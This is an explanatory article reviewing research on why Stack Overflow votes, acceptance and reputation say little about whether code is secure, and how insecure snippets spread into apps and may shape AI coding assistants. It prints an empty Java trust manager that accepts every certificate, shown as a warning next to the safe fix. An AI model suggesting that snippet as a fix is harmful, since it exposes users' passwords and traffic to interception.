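# Popular but insecure code: the gap between human approval and technical correctness

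## Approval, working code and secure code

An approval signal is any record that a person liked or accepted a piece of code, such as a vote, an "accepted" mark, a rating, a suggested edit that a programmer kept, or a change that a project's maintainers merged. Programmers use these signals to choose between pieces of code they have no time to study, and AI companies use them to train models that write code. A person who approves code has usually seen it run and give the right result. Code can give the right result and still let a stranger read all the data that passes through it, so approval may be good evidence that code works but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

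### How code earns approval

Much of the research on approval concerns Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008. Users post questions, and other users post answers, often with code ready to copy. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, and other users can vote answers up or down. These votes determine each answer's score and affect its author's reputation, a points total that unlocks privileges. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* that a new user starts with one point, can vote up at 15 and can vote down at 125. At 20,000 points, a user becomes a "trusted user", who may edit or delete other people's posts.

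According to Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the private edition that the company sells to businesses, an answer's author gains 10 points for an upvote and 15 for acceptance. A downvote on an answer takes 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter, who loses nothing by upvoting.

The green tick on an accepted Stack Overflow answer means only that the asker received an answer that "worked for them personally", as the company explains in *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*. Some askers never accept an answer, and those who do may leave the mark where it is after a better answer arrives. For years the site still showed the accepted answer first. Its staff eventually announced on Meta Stack Exchange, a forum about running Stack Overflow and its sister sites, that answers would be sorted by score instead, a change that came out of a project on outdated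 answers. A high score now puts an answer where more people will read it, copy it and vote on it.

Few people still ask questions on Stack Overflow. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives 207,169 new questions for March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 for September 2026. The monthly figure had already fallen by almost half when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then it collapsed. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in the surveys that Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) compares.

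The old answers are still in use, though. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reprints a statement in which the company says that AI developers use its content to train and improve their models. A coding assistant is an AI model that writes code on request; people call it a coding agent when it also reads files, runs commands and edits a project by itself. Its makers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code, much of it public. The model picks up whatever habits are common there, good and bad. In the preference training that follows, people compare or rate the model's outputs, and the makers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. They often use a reward model, a separate model that learns from the recorded preferences to score new outputs. They also use other kinds of training, such as rewarding code that passes tests.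 Human approval can thus influence an assistant through both the popular code it learned from and the ratings people gave its work.

### Working, secure, up to date

Code is functionally correct if it does what the programmer asked for on expected inputs. It is secure if it has no vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make the code do something its owner did not intend. It is up to date if it uses functions that their maintainers still recommend. A library function that maintainers tell programmers to stop using is called a deprecated API, though it often keeps working for years.

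A few successful runs on ordinary inputs are decent evidence that code works on such inputs, but poor evidence that it is secure. Secure code must withstand every input an attacker could devise, including ones no honest user would send.

Security specialists classify the flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a shared catalogue hosted by the American non-profit MITRE. According to MITRE's *New to CWE*, a "weakness" is a condition in software or hardware that could contribute to a vulnerability, and each type of weakness gets an arbitrary number. CWE-798, for example, covers passwords and keys written directly into the source code, a weakness that doesn't stop the program from logging in. CWE numbers identify types of mistake, while a vulnerability in a particular product gets an identifier from another list, CVE, once it is publicly known, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration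 (CWE)* notes.

Code can work, be secure and be up to date, but any one of these properties can be missing while the other two hold. Java's maintainers deprecated `Date.getHours()` in 1997, but it still returns the right hour and gives attackers nothing to exploit, so code that calls it can be functional and secure but a quarter of a century out of date. A post on the programming blog Literate Java explains how to make a popular Java library for web connections accept servers that it would normally distrust. The library's settings had changed radically in version 4.4, and the post updates the old trick for that version, "security aside", so that programmers can test against a server on their own machine. That code was current and worked, but it would be dangerous in a finished product. Trouble with certificates usually starts with code that is secure and up to date but doesn't do its job.

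### The certificate example

When a program opens an encrypted web connection, the server presents a certificate, a file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. Anyone can make such a file, so the program checks that an authority it already trusts has signed the certificate, directly or through a chain of other certificates. Java keeps its list of trusted authorities in a trust store.

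To save trouble, a company may sign the certificate for an internal server itself. Java then refuses the connection because no authority on its list has signed the certificate. Connect2id, a maker of login software, reproduces the error, which ends with the words "unable to find valid certification path to requested target". The check has worked, since the program cannot tell the company's server from an impostor's, but the error looks like a malfunction to a programmer in a hurry.

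The programmer searches for the error and finds a popular answer whose essential lines look like this:

```java
TrustManager[] trustAll = { new X509TrustManager() {
    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String t) { }
    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] c, String t) { }
    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() {
        return new X509Certificate[0];
    }
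} };
SSLContext tls = SSLContext.getInstance("TLS");
tls.init(null, trustAll, null);
```

A trust manager is the part of a Java program that decides whether to accept a certificate. Its method `checkServerTrusted` rejects a certificate by throwing an exception, Java's way of reporting an error, and accepts one by finishing without throwing. Here the braces after the method's name are empty, so the method never throws an exception and accepts every certificate. The last line installs this trust manager in the settings for the program's connections.

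Leaving the certificate-checking methods empty makes the error disappear. *MASTG-DEMO-0054*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, demonstrates this with a small Android app that anyone can run. The app connects to a site whose certificate has expired. It reports "Response OK" and prints the page when the empty methods are in place, but prints a certificate error when they are removed.

GitHub's *TrustManager that accepts all certificates* describes the attack this allows. When the program tries to reach its server, someone who controls part of the route, such as a café's wireless network, intercepts the connection and presents a home-made certificate bearing the server's name. The program calls the empty `checkServerTrusted` method, which returns, and the connection goes ahead. The traffic is still encrypted, but with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read whatever the program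 sends, including passwords, and change whatever comes back. If the attacker also relays the traffic to the real server, the user will notice nothing. MITRE catalogues this flaw as *CWE-295*, improper certificate validation, and lists real cases, including a mobile banking app that failed to check the server's name, which led to financial loss.

The safe repair is only slightly longer. The programmer obtains the internal server's certificate by some reliable means, loads it as `serverCert`, and tells Java to trust that one:

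```java
KeyStore store = KeyStore.getInstance(KeyStore.getDefaultType());
store.load(null, null);                 // start with an empty list
store.setCertificateEntry("internal", serverCert);
TrustManagerFactory f = TrustManagerFactory.getInstance(
        TrustManagerFactory.getDefaultAlgorithm());
f.init(store);
tls.init(null, f.getTrustManagers(), null);
```

Java's own trust manager does the checking again, against a list with a single entry. A program that also visits public sites should keep the ordinary settings for those. Connect2id suggests adding the certificate to Java's trust store, which needs no new code. For phone apps, Google's Android Developers documentation recommends a configuration file over a custom trust manager, even for test versions.

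Both repairs remove the error, and on the day the programmer tries them they behave identically.

### What the approver can see

Approval is likely to track function better than security, mainly because users can check function by running the code. The asker pastes it in and sees within a minute whether the error has gone. If it has, the asker accepts the answer, and later visitors with the same error run the same test and vote. They don't learn whether the code is secure, because no attacker is on the network during the test. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) reports that answers about Android programming often supply functional code, and that much of it threatens security.

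The harm tends to come late and to fall on someone else, such as a customer whose password leaks, perhaps years afterwards, and who has never heard of the answer and has no vote on it. Even the app's developers may see no failure. CommonsWare's *About Those X509TrustManager Emails* (2016) describes developers who learned of this flaw when Google emailed to warn them that their apps ignored certificate errors.

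Approvers miss functional bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Someone who tries a date calculation in March will not find out that it fails on 29 February. But other users run into that sort of bug by accident and comment on the answer or downvote it, so ordinary use slowly corrects functional mistakes. It does much less to correct vulnerabilities, because an attacker searches for the rare input deliberately and has every reason not to report it.

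Votes come from readers as well as from people who run the code, and some readers are experts who can see within seconds what is wrong with an empty `checkServerTrusted`. The Stack Overflow snippet that Fischer and colleagues reprinted as an example in 2019 even includes a comment saying that the trust manager does not validate certificates. Votes could carry security information if enough voters knew what to look for and cared. But users need only 15 reputation points to upvote, with no security expertise required, and an expert's downvote counts the same as an upvote from someone whose error has just vanished. Some flaws are also much harder to spot. MITRE lists Apple's "goto fail" bug under the same CWE number as the empty `checkServerTrusted`. In that bug, a misplaced instruction made the program skip the certificate check, and misleading indentation may have hidden the mistake from reviewers.

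If the argument is right, approval and security should be only weakly linked, and most weakly where spotting the flaw takes specialist knowledge. In 2019, Fischer and colleagues found that the insecure Java answers in their sample had a higher average score than the secure ones. That doesn't follow from the argument, and explaining it would take something more than people failing to notice flaws.

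### When secure code stops being secure

In the examples so far, the flaw was there from the start and the approvers missed it. The argument is harder to make for code that was secure when people approved it and became insecure later without being changed.

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures depend on such functions because the signer signs the fingerprint, not the file. The scheme is safe only as long as nobody can produce a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. An answer that recommended SHA-1 for signatures in 2010 described ordinary practice. Cryptographers had theoretical doubts, but nobody had shown a collision. In February 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

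Judgements about which code is secure change over time. Fischer and colleagues (2017) labelled snippets with SHA-1 as secure because the function fell short of best practice but was not easy to exploit. In 2019, Fischer and an entirely different group of co-authors counted SHA-1 as insecure for signatures and stored credentials. Both teams accepted version 1.1 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, but the body that sets internet standards retired that version in 2021.

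A broken hash function can defeat the certificate check as completely as an empty method does. An authority signs a certificate's fingerprint, which is computed with a hash function. An attacker who can produce collisions creates a harmless certificate and a dangerous one with the same fingerprint, gets the authority to sign the harmless one, and copies the signature to the other. The dangerous certificate can make its holder a certificate authority. GCVE's *CWE-295*, a vulnerability database entry on improper certificate validation, links this attack to that weakness. Any program that still accepts signatures made with the broken hash function will then accept the attacker's certificates, however carefully the programmer wrote its trust manager.

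The argument about what an approver can observe needs amending for this case. The voters of 2010 overlooked nothing. A panel of cryptographers might have approved the same answer, and every attack method known at the time would have failed against the running program. Expertise at the time of approval does not help when the relevant knowledge comes later.

The asymmetry between function and security remains, however, and probably grows as an answer ages. If a new version of a library removes a function, the old answer stops working, and the next person to try it says so. KIberblick mentions such comments, which warn that a solution no longer works from version 3 on. When a hash function becomes insecure, the code still produces the same fingerprints as before, and no error message prompts anyone to change their vote. The score also still includes every vote from the years when the advice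 was good. Someone needs to check an approved answer like this again when the cryptography changes, but neither the votes nor the accepted mark gives anyone a reason to.

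## Do votes, acceptance and reputation identify secure answers?

The statistical tests in Fischer and colleagues' 2019 study of Java answers support the conclusion that a reader can learn almost nothing about an answer's security from its score. Insecure answers had a higher average score, and the researchers wrote that users seemed more attracted to them, but the tests don't support that stronger claim.

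### Sorting secure answers from insecure ones

Fischer and colleagues searched a public copy of Stack Overflow's posts for answers to questions with tags such as `java`, `android` and `ssl`. They kept the code snippets that seemed to use a security library, meaning one for tasks such as encryption or checking certificates. This left 25,855 snippets in 23,224 answers, too many to read, so they used a program to group very similar snippets and read only the 8,690 that had at least one near-copy in the collection. The sample therefore over-represents code that people repeat, and its threads tended to have more views than the ones left out. That suits a study of popular advice, but the percentages may not hold for rarer code.

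The researchers checked each snippet against a fixed list of insecure practices, such as trusting every certificate, writing an encryption key into the code, and storing passwords with MD5, a hash function even weaker than SHA-1. They labelled a snippet insecure if it matched anything on the list, secure if it used a security library and matched nothing, and irrelevant otherwise. Almost two thirds of the snippets were irrelevant. An answer with even one insecure snippet counted as insecure. This gave 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones (45%).

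Code for encrypted web connections (SSL/TLS) did worst. Of the 505 answers about it, 355 (70%) were insecure, compared with about a third in the other categories.

However, the strict rules for SSL/TLS required code to name a TLS version of at least 1.1, because requesting "TLS" without a version could produce version 1.0 in the Java of the time. The safe fix in the certificate example doesn't name a version, so these rules would have grouped it with the code that accepts any certificate. Some of the 355 answers may also check certificates properly.

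### How a few popular answers move an average

The study compared the two groups on five measures:

| Measure | Secure answers (average) | Insecure answers (average) | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's score | 5 | 14 | 0.97 | not given |
| Comments | 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Author's reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Times users bookmarked the question | 8 | 15 | 0.09 | not given |
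| Views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 | 0.0015 | 0.10 |

The p-values come from the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. It ranks all the answers from lowest to highest score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if score and security were unrelated. For scores it was 0.97, which indicates almost no difference between the groups.

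Secure and insecure answers can average 5 and 14 and still have almost identical rankings, because a few very popular answers can raise an average on their own. Suppose ten secure answers have scores of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 17, which average 5. Ten insecure answers have the same scores, except that the top one has 107 instead of 17, which raises their average to 14. The test would find no significant difference, because it uses only the order of the scores and not how far apart they are.

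An average gap of 9 points across 644 insecure answers adds up to about 5,800 points. Six answers with scores around 1,000 could account for all of it.

The effect size in the table is Cliff's delta, which measures how much more often one group has the higher value than the lower one when secure and insecure answers are paired at random. A delta of 0.10 for views means that, ignoring ties, the insecure answer's thread has more views in about 55 out of 100 pairs and fewer in 45. Under the convention used in the study, anything below 0.147 is negligible. The differences in views, comments and reputation were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but they were tiny. The sample was large enough to detect differences of that size, so the lack of a significant difference in scores is probably not just due to too little data.

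The one exception was answers about generating random numbers, where insecure answers averaged 21 points and secure ones averaged 1 (p = 0.04, with a large effect size of 0.58). But this category held only about thirty answers, 2% of the total, and this was one of thirty such comparisons, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Uninformative or misleading?

In the larger 2019 sample, insecure answers did not reliably score higher or lower than secure ones, so choosing the less popular answer was no safer than choosing the more popular one. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues had expected insecure answers to score lower, since users are supposed to upvote what is useful. If insecure answers had reliably scored higher, votes would have been misleading rather than just uninformative. A cautious programmer could then have done better by choosing the answer with fewer votes, and a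 company that used votes as training labels would have been teaching its model to prefer insecure code.

The averages are still useful for estimating how many people see insecure code. Multiplying the average views by the number of answers in each group suggests that about 62% of views went to threads with insecure answers, although insecure answers made up only 45% of the sample. The estimate is rough because Stack Overflow counts views per thread, and some threads contain several of the sampled answers. A few insecure answers with very large audiences can do a lot of harm even if popularity is not a useful sign that an answer is insecure.

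The comparison also pools answers to different questions, while a programmer usually chooses between answers to the same one. The pooled figures don't rule out that the most secure answer tends to score highest within each thread, even though scores across the whole site show no such pattern. This could happen if, for example, insecure answers cluster in the busiest threads.

Comments may be a better guide than votes. Insecure SSL/TLS answers drew slightly more comments than secure ones, with an effect size of 0.20, the most reliable difference in that category. The extra comments could just reflect confusion about the code, but some are warnings, and unlike a downvote, a warning can explain what is wrong. Readers can't count on finding a warning, though. In the largest group of insecure duplicates, 32 near-copies of code much like the certificate example, only six answers had a comment about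 the vulnerability, and one answer itself warned against using the code in a finished product. The other 25 had no warning.

### Acceptance and reputation

Acceptance was as poor a guide to security as votes were. Askers had accepted 297 of the 785 secure answers (38%) and 239 of the 644 insecure ones (37%). A reader who used only accepted answers would have gotten insecure code 45% of the time, the same as by picking from the sample at random.

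Reputation was a slightly better guide. Trusted users, those with at least 20,000 points, wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of these (34%) were insecure. The remaining figures imply that 47% of everyone else's answers were insecure, so a trusted user's name was weak evidence that an answer was secure. Fischer and colleagues present the 34% as a sign that reputation is unreliable, and it is a poor rate for anyone deciding whether to paste code into a product. Reputation may have been least useful for SSL/TLS answers, where the danger was greatest. There, users who posted insecure code had a higher average reputation than those who posted secure code (15,695 against 14,447), though the difference was not significant.

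This is probably because reputation is a single total for everything a person does on the site. Someone who earned it by answering questions about screen layouts has the same score when giving advice about encryption. One Android expert with 17,700 points, in the top 2% of users, had posted nine insecure snippets, seven with an outdated version of TLS and two that trusted every certificate. The researchers found no sign of bad intent. Another user, with 27,700 points, supplied almost identical code for two modes of the same cipher because two askers had requested different ones. The user did not mention that one of the modes, ECB, turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of encrypted data, so patterns in the original remain visible.

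The points system also rewards quantity. Fischer and colleagues found 109 users who had pasted the same code under several questions. In a sample of 103 groups of such duplicates, 45% of the pairs they examined did not directly answer the question. They suggest giving users a separate reputation score for each subject, which would at least let readers see whether an author had earned any points for security.

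### Why some insecure answers become so popular

Secure and insecure answers rank almost equally, so users show no general preference for insecure code. The simplest explanation for why a few insecure answers become so popular may be that they offer an easy way to get rid of common errors. For example, disabling the certificate check takes less work than the safe fix, which requires the server's certificate.

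Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2017), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, read 497 threads about Java security from 2008 to 2016, all with accepted answers, and judged whether each accepted solution was safe. One recurring problem involved Spring Security, a popular framework that protects Java websites against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a bank transfer. Spring Security rejects requests that lack a secret token, including those from the site's own forms until the developer adds the token to them. In five of the twelve threads on this protection, the asker's program was failing, and the accepted answer in all five was to turn the protection off. One asker was delighted and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default".

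The same pattern appears in the duplicates that Fischer and colleagues examined. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 near-copies in the largest insecure group, or 41%. The largest secure group held 65 near-copies of code for connecting an Android app to Facebook's login service. Most were relevant to the question but didn't solve the problem, and askers accepted only 28% of them. Two groups are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that askers accept code because it makes the error go away.

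However, askers don't always accept the easiest code. Meng and colleagues describe an asker who wanted to skip the certificate check but accepted an answer that loaded the trusted servers' certificates instead, which is essentially the safe fix from the certificate example.

Age is another possible cause, since older answers have had longer to collect votes. The insecure answers in the 2019 study were older on the whole, but the effect size was only 0.07, too small to make a typical insecure answer much more popular. Age could still matter if the few answers with enormous scores are old, but we can't tell that from the averages. Some insecure answers were also written after the danger was known. Suggestions to use MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after the spying program Flame had exploited its weakness.

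Audience size probably explains a good part of the gap. The threads with insecure answers had about twice as many views, so if scores rose in proportion to views, insecure answers would have averaged about 10 points instead of 14. On this rough estimate, around half of the difference comes from the popularity of the questions, and common errors attract both large audiences and quick fixes.

### Other languages and other yardsticks

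Estimates of the share of insecure answers for other programming languages range from 2% to well over half, mainly because the studies counted different things.

Meng and colleagues judged each accepted answer by considering the whole thread, including the comments and what the asker was trying to protect. This method is more sensitive to context than a fixed list, but it is slow, so their samples were very small. They found insecure accepted answers in nine of eleven threads on using SSL/TLS and in three of six on storing passwords. These counts depend heavily on which threads are included. In six threads about Java failing to find a valid certificate, only two accepted answers switched off the certificate check.

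In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Cppcheck, which checks C and C++ code for flaws without running it. They scanned 646,716 snippets of at least five lines, from 490,778 answers in a December 2018 copy of the site, and found weaknesses in about 2% of the answers. They checked 100 of the reported weaknesses by hand, and 85 were real. That check could not show what Cppcheck had missed, and the tool covers only 59 of the 89 CWE types that apply to these languages. Many of the weaknesses it found may also pose little danger. More than half of those in the current versions of the answers were uses of uninitialised resources, and the authors found no publicly recorded vulnerability of that type in a real product.

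Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019) searched the text of Python answers for functions that programmers are known to use insecurely. According to *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024), they looked for six kinds of insecure practice, such as code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own code. They found at least one in 3,685 of 529,054 blocks of code. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), who repeated this study and five others in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, explain that all the answers belonged to questions that were cited in Python code on the code-sharing site GitHub.

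| Study | Code examined | How the researchers judged it | Share found insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues (2019) | Duplicated Java code that uses security libraries | People applied fixed rules | 45% of answers |
| Meng and colleagues | Accepted answers in Java security threads | People read the whole thread | 9 of 11 on SSL/TLS, 5 of 12 on request forgery, 3 of 6 on passwords |
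| Rahman and colleagues | Python answers to questions cited on GitHub | A program searched for known risky functions | 7.1% of answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | C and C++ snippets of five lines or more | Cppcheck looked for known weaknesses | 2% of answers |

The Java and C++ results in this table are not directly comparable, so they don't show that C++ answers are safer. The 2019 Java study looked only at code that uses security libraries, where a security mistake is always possible, while the C and C++ study included every sort of code, from sorting a list to printing a date. The studies also looked for different flaws. The Java study's rules could not catch memory errors, and Cppcheck did not test for empty certificate checks.

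Even a single study can yield very different rates for the same code. The Python researchers found insecure practices in 0.7% of code blocks and 7.1% of answers, and 18.1% of the questions had at least one insecure answer.

Comparisons within a study are more useful here because they judge popular and unpopular answers by the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues found a median score of 0 or 1 regardless of how many weaknesses an answer contained. They report no significant correlation between score and number of weaknesses, although their p-value of 0.01 would normally count as significant. In a very large collection, even a trivial correlation can produce such a p-value, and the medians suggest that any link is slight.

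They also note that 73% of the weaknesses were in answers that the asker had not accepted. This is little evidence that accepted answers are more secure unless we know what share of all C and C++ answers were not accepted. A question can have only one accepted answer, so most answers are never accepted. In the 2019 Java sample, 62% of all answers were not accepted.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared users' reputation at the time of posting and found that the median for code without weaknesses was at least three times the median for code with them. The Python study found no significant difference in reputation between users who posted secure answers and those who posted insecure ones. Together with the modest advantage of trusted users in Java, these results suggest that reputation gives some indication of security in some languages, which no one has shown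 for votes.

### Repeating the studies on newer data

These figures describe Stack Overflow at a particular moment, and users keep adding and editing answers. Jallow and Bugiel therefore repeated six studies on data from 2022 or 2023. Four gave significantly different results, while the results of the other two, both on cryptography in Java, stayed stable. The changes did not all go in the same direction, and some came from the measuring tools.

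In Python, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, and the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. Jallow and Bugiel reproduced the original counts on the old data, which makes this one of the more convincing changes. But the number of snippets open to code injection more than doubled, while weak ciphers and insecure connections became rarer. Reputation still made no significant difference.

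The share of C and C++ snippets with weaknesses may have fallen slightly, although Jallow and Bugiel conclude that the site now contains proportionally more vulnerable code. They report that the number of flagged snippets rose from 11,748 to 30,254 (158%), while the number of snippets long enough to qualify grew by only 30%. Most of the increase in flagged snippets came from changes in the analysis. Jallow and Bugiel could not obtain the original software, so they rebuilt the method, which alone raised the count for the old data to 16,533. Switching to a newer version of Cppcheck raised it to 24,699, still on the old data. Only the last step, to 30,254, came from the newer posts. With the same version of Cppcheck on both sets of data, the number of flagged snippets grew by 22% or 24%, depending on the version, which is less than the 30% growth in qualifying snippets.

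A similar problem affects the finding about edits. In the original study, a third of the flawed snippets that users had revised ended up with fewer weaknesses, compared with only 4% in the repeat. The number of improved snippets dropped from 1,218 to 221. Edits made before 2018 were still on record for the repeat, so the different tools probably explain most of the drop.

The third study whose results changed had tested DICOS, a tool by Hong and colleagues that searches an answer's editing history for signs of security fixes. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, fell from 91% to 11%. Jallow and Bugiel attribute this to changes in the code on Stack Overflow. But when they ran the published tool on the original data, it flagged 26,550 posts, while its creators had reported 12,458, so the published version may differ from the one its creators used. The fourth study counted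 violations of JavaScript coding rules, which rose from about 12 per snippet to 29. Most concerned style, such as missing semicolons, and have little bearing on security.

For the two Java studies, "stable" means that old insecure code mostly stayed insecure. It does not describe the proportion of insecure code among answers written since. The classifier that Fischer and colleagues used in one of the studies, published in 2017, to sort code into secure and insecure was no longer available. Jallow and Bugiel therefore could not measure newer answers and instead followed up the snippets already labelled. Of the 2,370 they could trace from 2016, only nine had changed from insecure to secure by 2023. In the other study's set of 16,343 snippets, edits over five years changed the label of eight.

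The older percentages, such as 7.1% for Python and 2% for C and C++, were each measured in a particular year with a particular tool, so it would be unsafe to quote them as the state of Stack Overflow today. The 2019 study of Java votes was not among the six. Its authors labelled the code by hand, so repeating the study would require new labellers.

The relationship between approval and security may be steadier than the rates of insecure code, because a change that affects accepted and unaccepted answers equally does not alter the comparison between them. A repeat of the DICOS study provides a small test of this. The original researchers found insecure code in 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others, while the repeat found it in 7.72% and 6.61%. The rates roughly quadrupled, but accepted and unaccepted answers differed little both times. Only 11% of the warnings were correct, so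 the rates are poor estimates of how much code is insecure.

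## What happens to approved code as it is copied and ages

A programmer who copies an answer from Stack Overflow takes the code without its votes, comments or later edits. If someone then points out or corrects a flaw on the site, the copy stays as it was unless the programmer goes back to look, which programmers rarely seem to do.

### Insecure code in phone apps

In a 2017 study, Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million free Android apps from Google's app store for security-related code that also appeared on Stack Overflow. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Both figures depend heavily on one very common snippet and on what the researchers counted as a match.

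The researchers started with 3,834 distinct snippets that used a security library, taken from Android questions and answers. They labelled the 1,360 from answers by hand and used these to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Its only input was which words and symbols a snippet contained. In its best test run, it sorted 90% of the snippets correctly but missed 19 of the 84 insecure ones. In total, the researchers counted 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure.

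Matching these snippets to apps was harder, because app stores distribute compiled programs without their source code. The researchers converted snippets and apps into the same intermediate form and built a graph of each method showing how data passes between its instructions. They counted an app as containing a snippet if every method in the snippet had a counterpart in the app. The two methods' graphs had to be at least 91% similar, and the app's method had to include all of the snippet's constants, such as encryption keys, and its calls to security libraries.

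This procedure cannot handle the empty methods in the certificate example, which have no instructions to draw, so the researchers identified those methods by name. An empty trust manager was the most common insecure snippet, appearing in 180,388 apps, or 92% of those with any insecure code. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, about 3% of all apps in the study.

The results are good evidence that about one app in seven contained an empty trust manager, but much weaker evidence that the code came from Stack Overflow. Empty trust managers all look alike, whether a developer copied one from the site, found it on a blog, wrote it from scratch or got it with a third-party library. The researchers acknowledge that they did not prove where the code came from. They consider Stack Overflow likely because developers rely on it heavily and because snippets with more views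 turned up in more apps.

Users had not necessarily approved the code as a solution, either. Of the 183,268 apps with insecure code for encrypted connections, 182,659 matched a snippet in a question, and only 22,040 matched one in an answer. A question about a different problem may include code that happens to accept every certificate.

The 97.9% figure is also easy to misread. Safe certificate checking usually takes no special code, so the search finds nothing in an app that keeps the normal check. Only 441 apps contained a secure snippet for encrypted connections. For hash functions, by contrast, 4,012 apps had secure snippets and 14 had insecure ones.

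Warnings on the site did not stop the copying. Snippets with a security warning in the comments appeared in more apps than snippets without one, and the most common snippet had several warnings. This is probably because busy threads get both more warnings and more copying. Among insecure answers, the quarter found in the most apps averaged 11,915 views, compared with 7,805 for the quarter found in the fewest.

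### Does Stack Overflow make code less secure?

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested this directly in a laboratory experiment, first published as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. They gave 54 people, most of them students, four Android programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each task. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth any website as well as the books. The instructions did not mention security. In one task, much like the certificate example, participants had to switch an app to an encrypted connection, but the server's certificate was for a different name.

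| Information source | Tasks with working code | Working code that was secure | Tasks with working, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51% (18 of 35) | 34% |
| Books | 66% | 73% (27 of 37) | 48% |
| Official documentation | 40% | 86% (18 of 21) | 34% |

The last column, which multiplies the two before it, shows that people with Stack Overflow produced working, secure code about as often as people with the official documentation. But the Stack Overflow group also completed another third of their tasks with insecure code, while the documentation group mostly had no working code in the rest of their tasks. In a real project, that difference favours the documentation, because an insecure feature looks finished, whereas a missing one is obvious and someone will have to finish it.

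The documentation group's 86% may overstate its performance, since it covers only completed tasks and participants who noticed a security problem sometimes gave up. In the certificate task, 20 people across all groups mentioned security while working, and nine of them later abandoned the task because they found it too difficult or slow. The books did well on both measures, so a source can be both secure and useful, but only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

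That group's working code was secure 66% of the time (19 of 29), not significantly different from the Stack Overflow group's rate. Its members often began with the official documentation, then pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Experience didn't help much with security. The 14 professionals completed more tasks than the others, but a similar share of their working code was secure (69%, against 66% for the others).

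Acar and colleagues also read the 41 relevant threads that participants had visited. Twenty contained code ready to paste, and in ten of those, all the code was insecure. Only three of those ten threads discussed the danger. One participant recognised the problem, remarking "I know this is a very bad idea", but used the code anyway.

### Why developers reuse insecure code

In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, Bai, Akgul and Mazurek looked more closely at the reasons by studying developers whose own projects contained insecure code. They picked Stack Overflow posts with cryptographic mistakes, such as a fixed encryption key, and searched GitHub for projects with very similar code. They then surveyed 133 of the developers and interviewed 15, without mentioning the flaw in the invitation.

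Most developers knew that code from a forum could be risky. Of the 104 who explained how they judged its quality, 25 said they tried to understand it and 14 said they wrote tests. Another 20 cared mainly about whether it ran; as one put it, "I try them out, if they work, I use them." Only eight mentioned upvotes, though votes may still affect what developers copy because they help determine which answer a visitor sees first.

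The interviews suggest that developers check forum code less carefully in practice. Twelve of the 15 interviewees had used online forums for the project in question, but only four said they had considered security when doing so. Eight of the 15 explained the flaw by saying security had not been a priority. Four said they had not known enough to check the code. Others trusted their own ability to vet it or thought security was a job for a specialist team or an outside service. Nobody had told them about the flaw before, yet after the interviews only two fixed it. One deleted the project, one closed their GitHub account and 11 did nothing.

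Some of this indifference was probably reasonable. Seven interviewees said the flaw did not matter in their project, and a few of the projects were coursework or had hardly any users. The developers were also explaining mistakes that a researcher had just shown them, which makes people defensive. Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who reused secure code, so they could not tell whether those developers behave differently.

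### Corrections that never reach the copies

A developer who checks an answer carefully can still end up with a known flaw if the warning comes after they copy the code. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, by Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, studied how often this happens by comparing every version of 1.5 million Stack Overflow snippets with the code in 11,479 popular GitHub projects. When several snippets matched the same piece of a project, the researchers chose the most likely source, preferring closer matches, answers over questions, and popular posts over less popular ones. When tested on code whose developers had named their source, this method picked the right post 96.5% of the time.

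The projects contained 4,755 snippet versions, and 2,405 of these (51%) were outdated, meaning that someone had since edited the snippet on Stack Overflow. The outdated versions appeared in 22,735 files and affected almost a fifth of all the projects. The researchers included only snippets that had been edited at least once, so the 51% does not apply to copied code in general. They found no project that had carried over an edit from Stack Overflow after copying the code.

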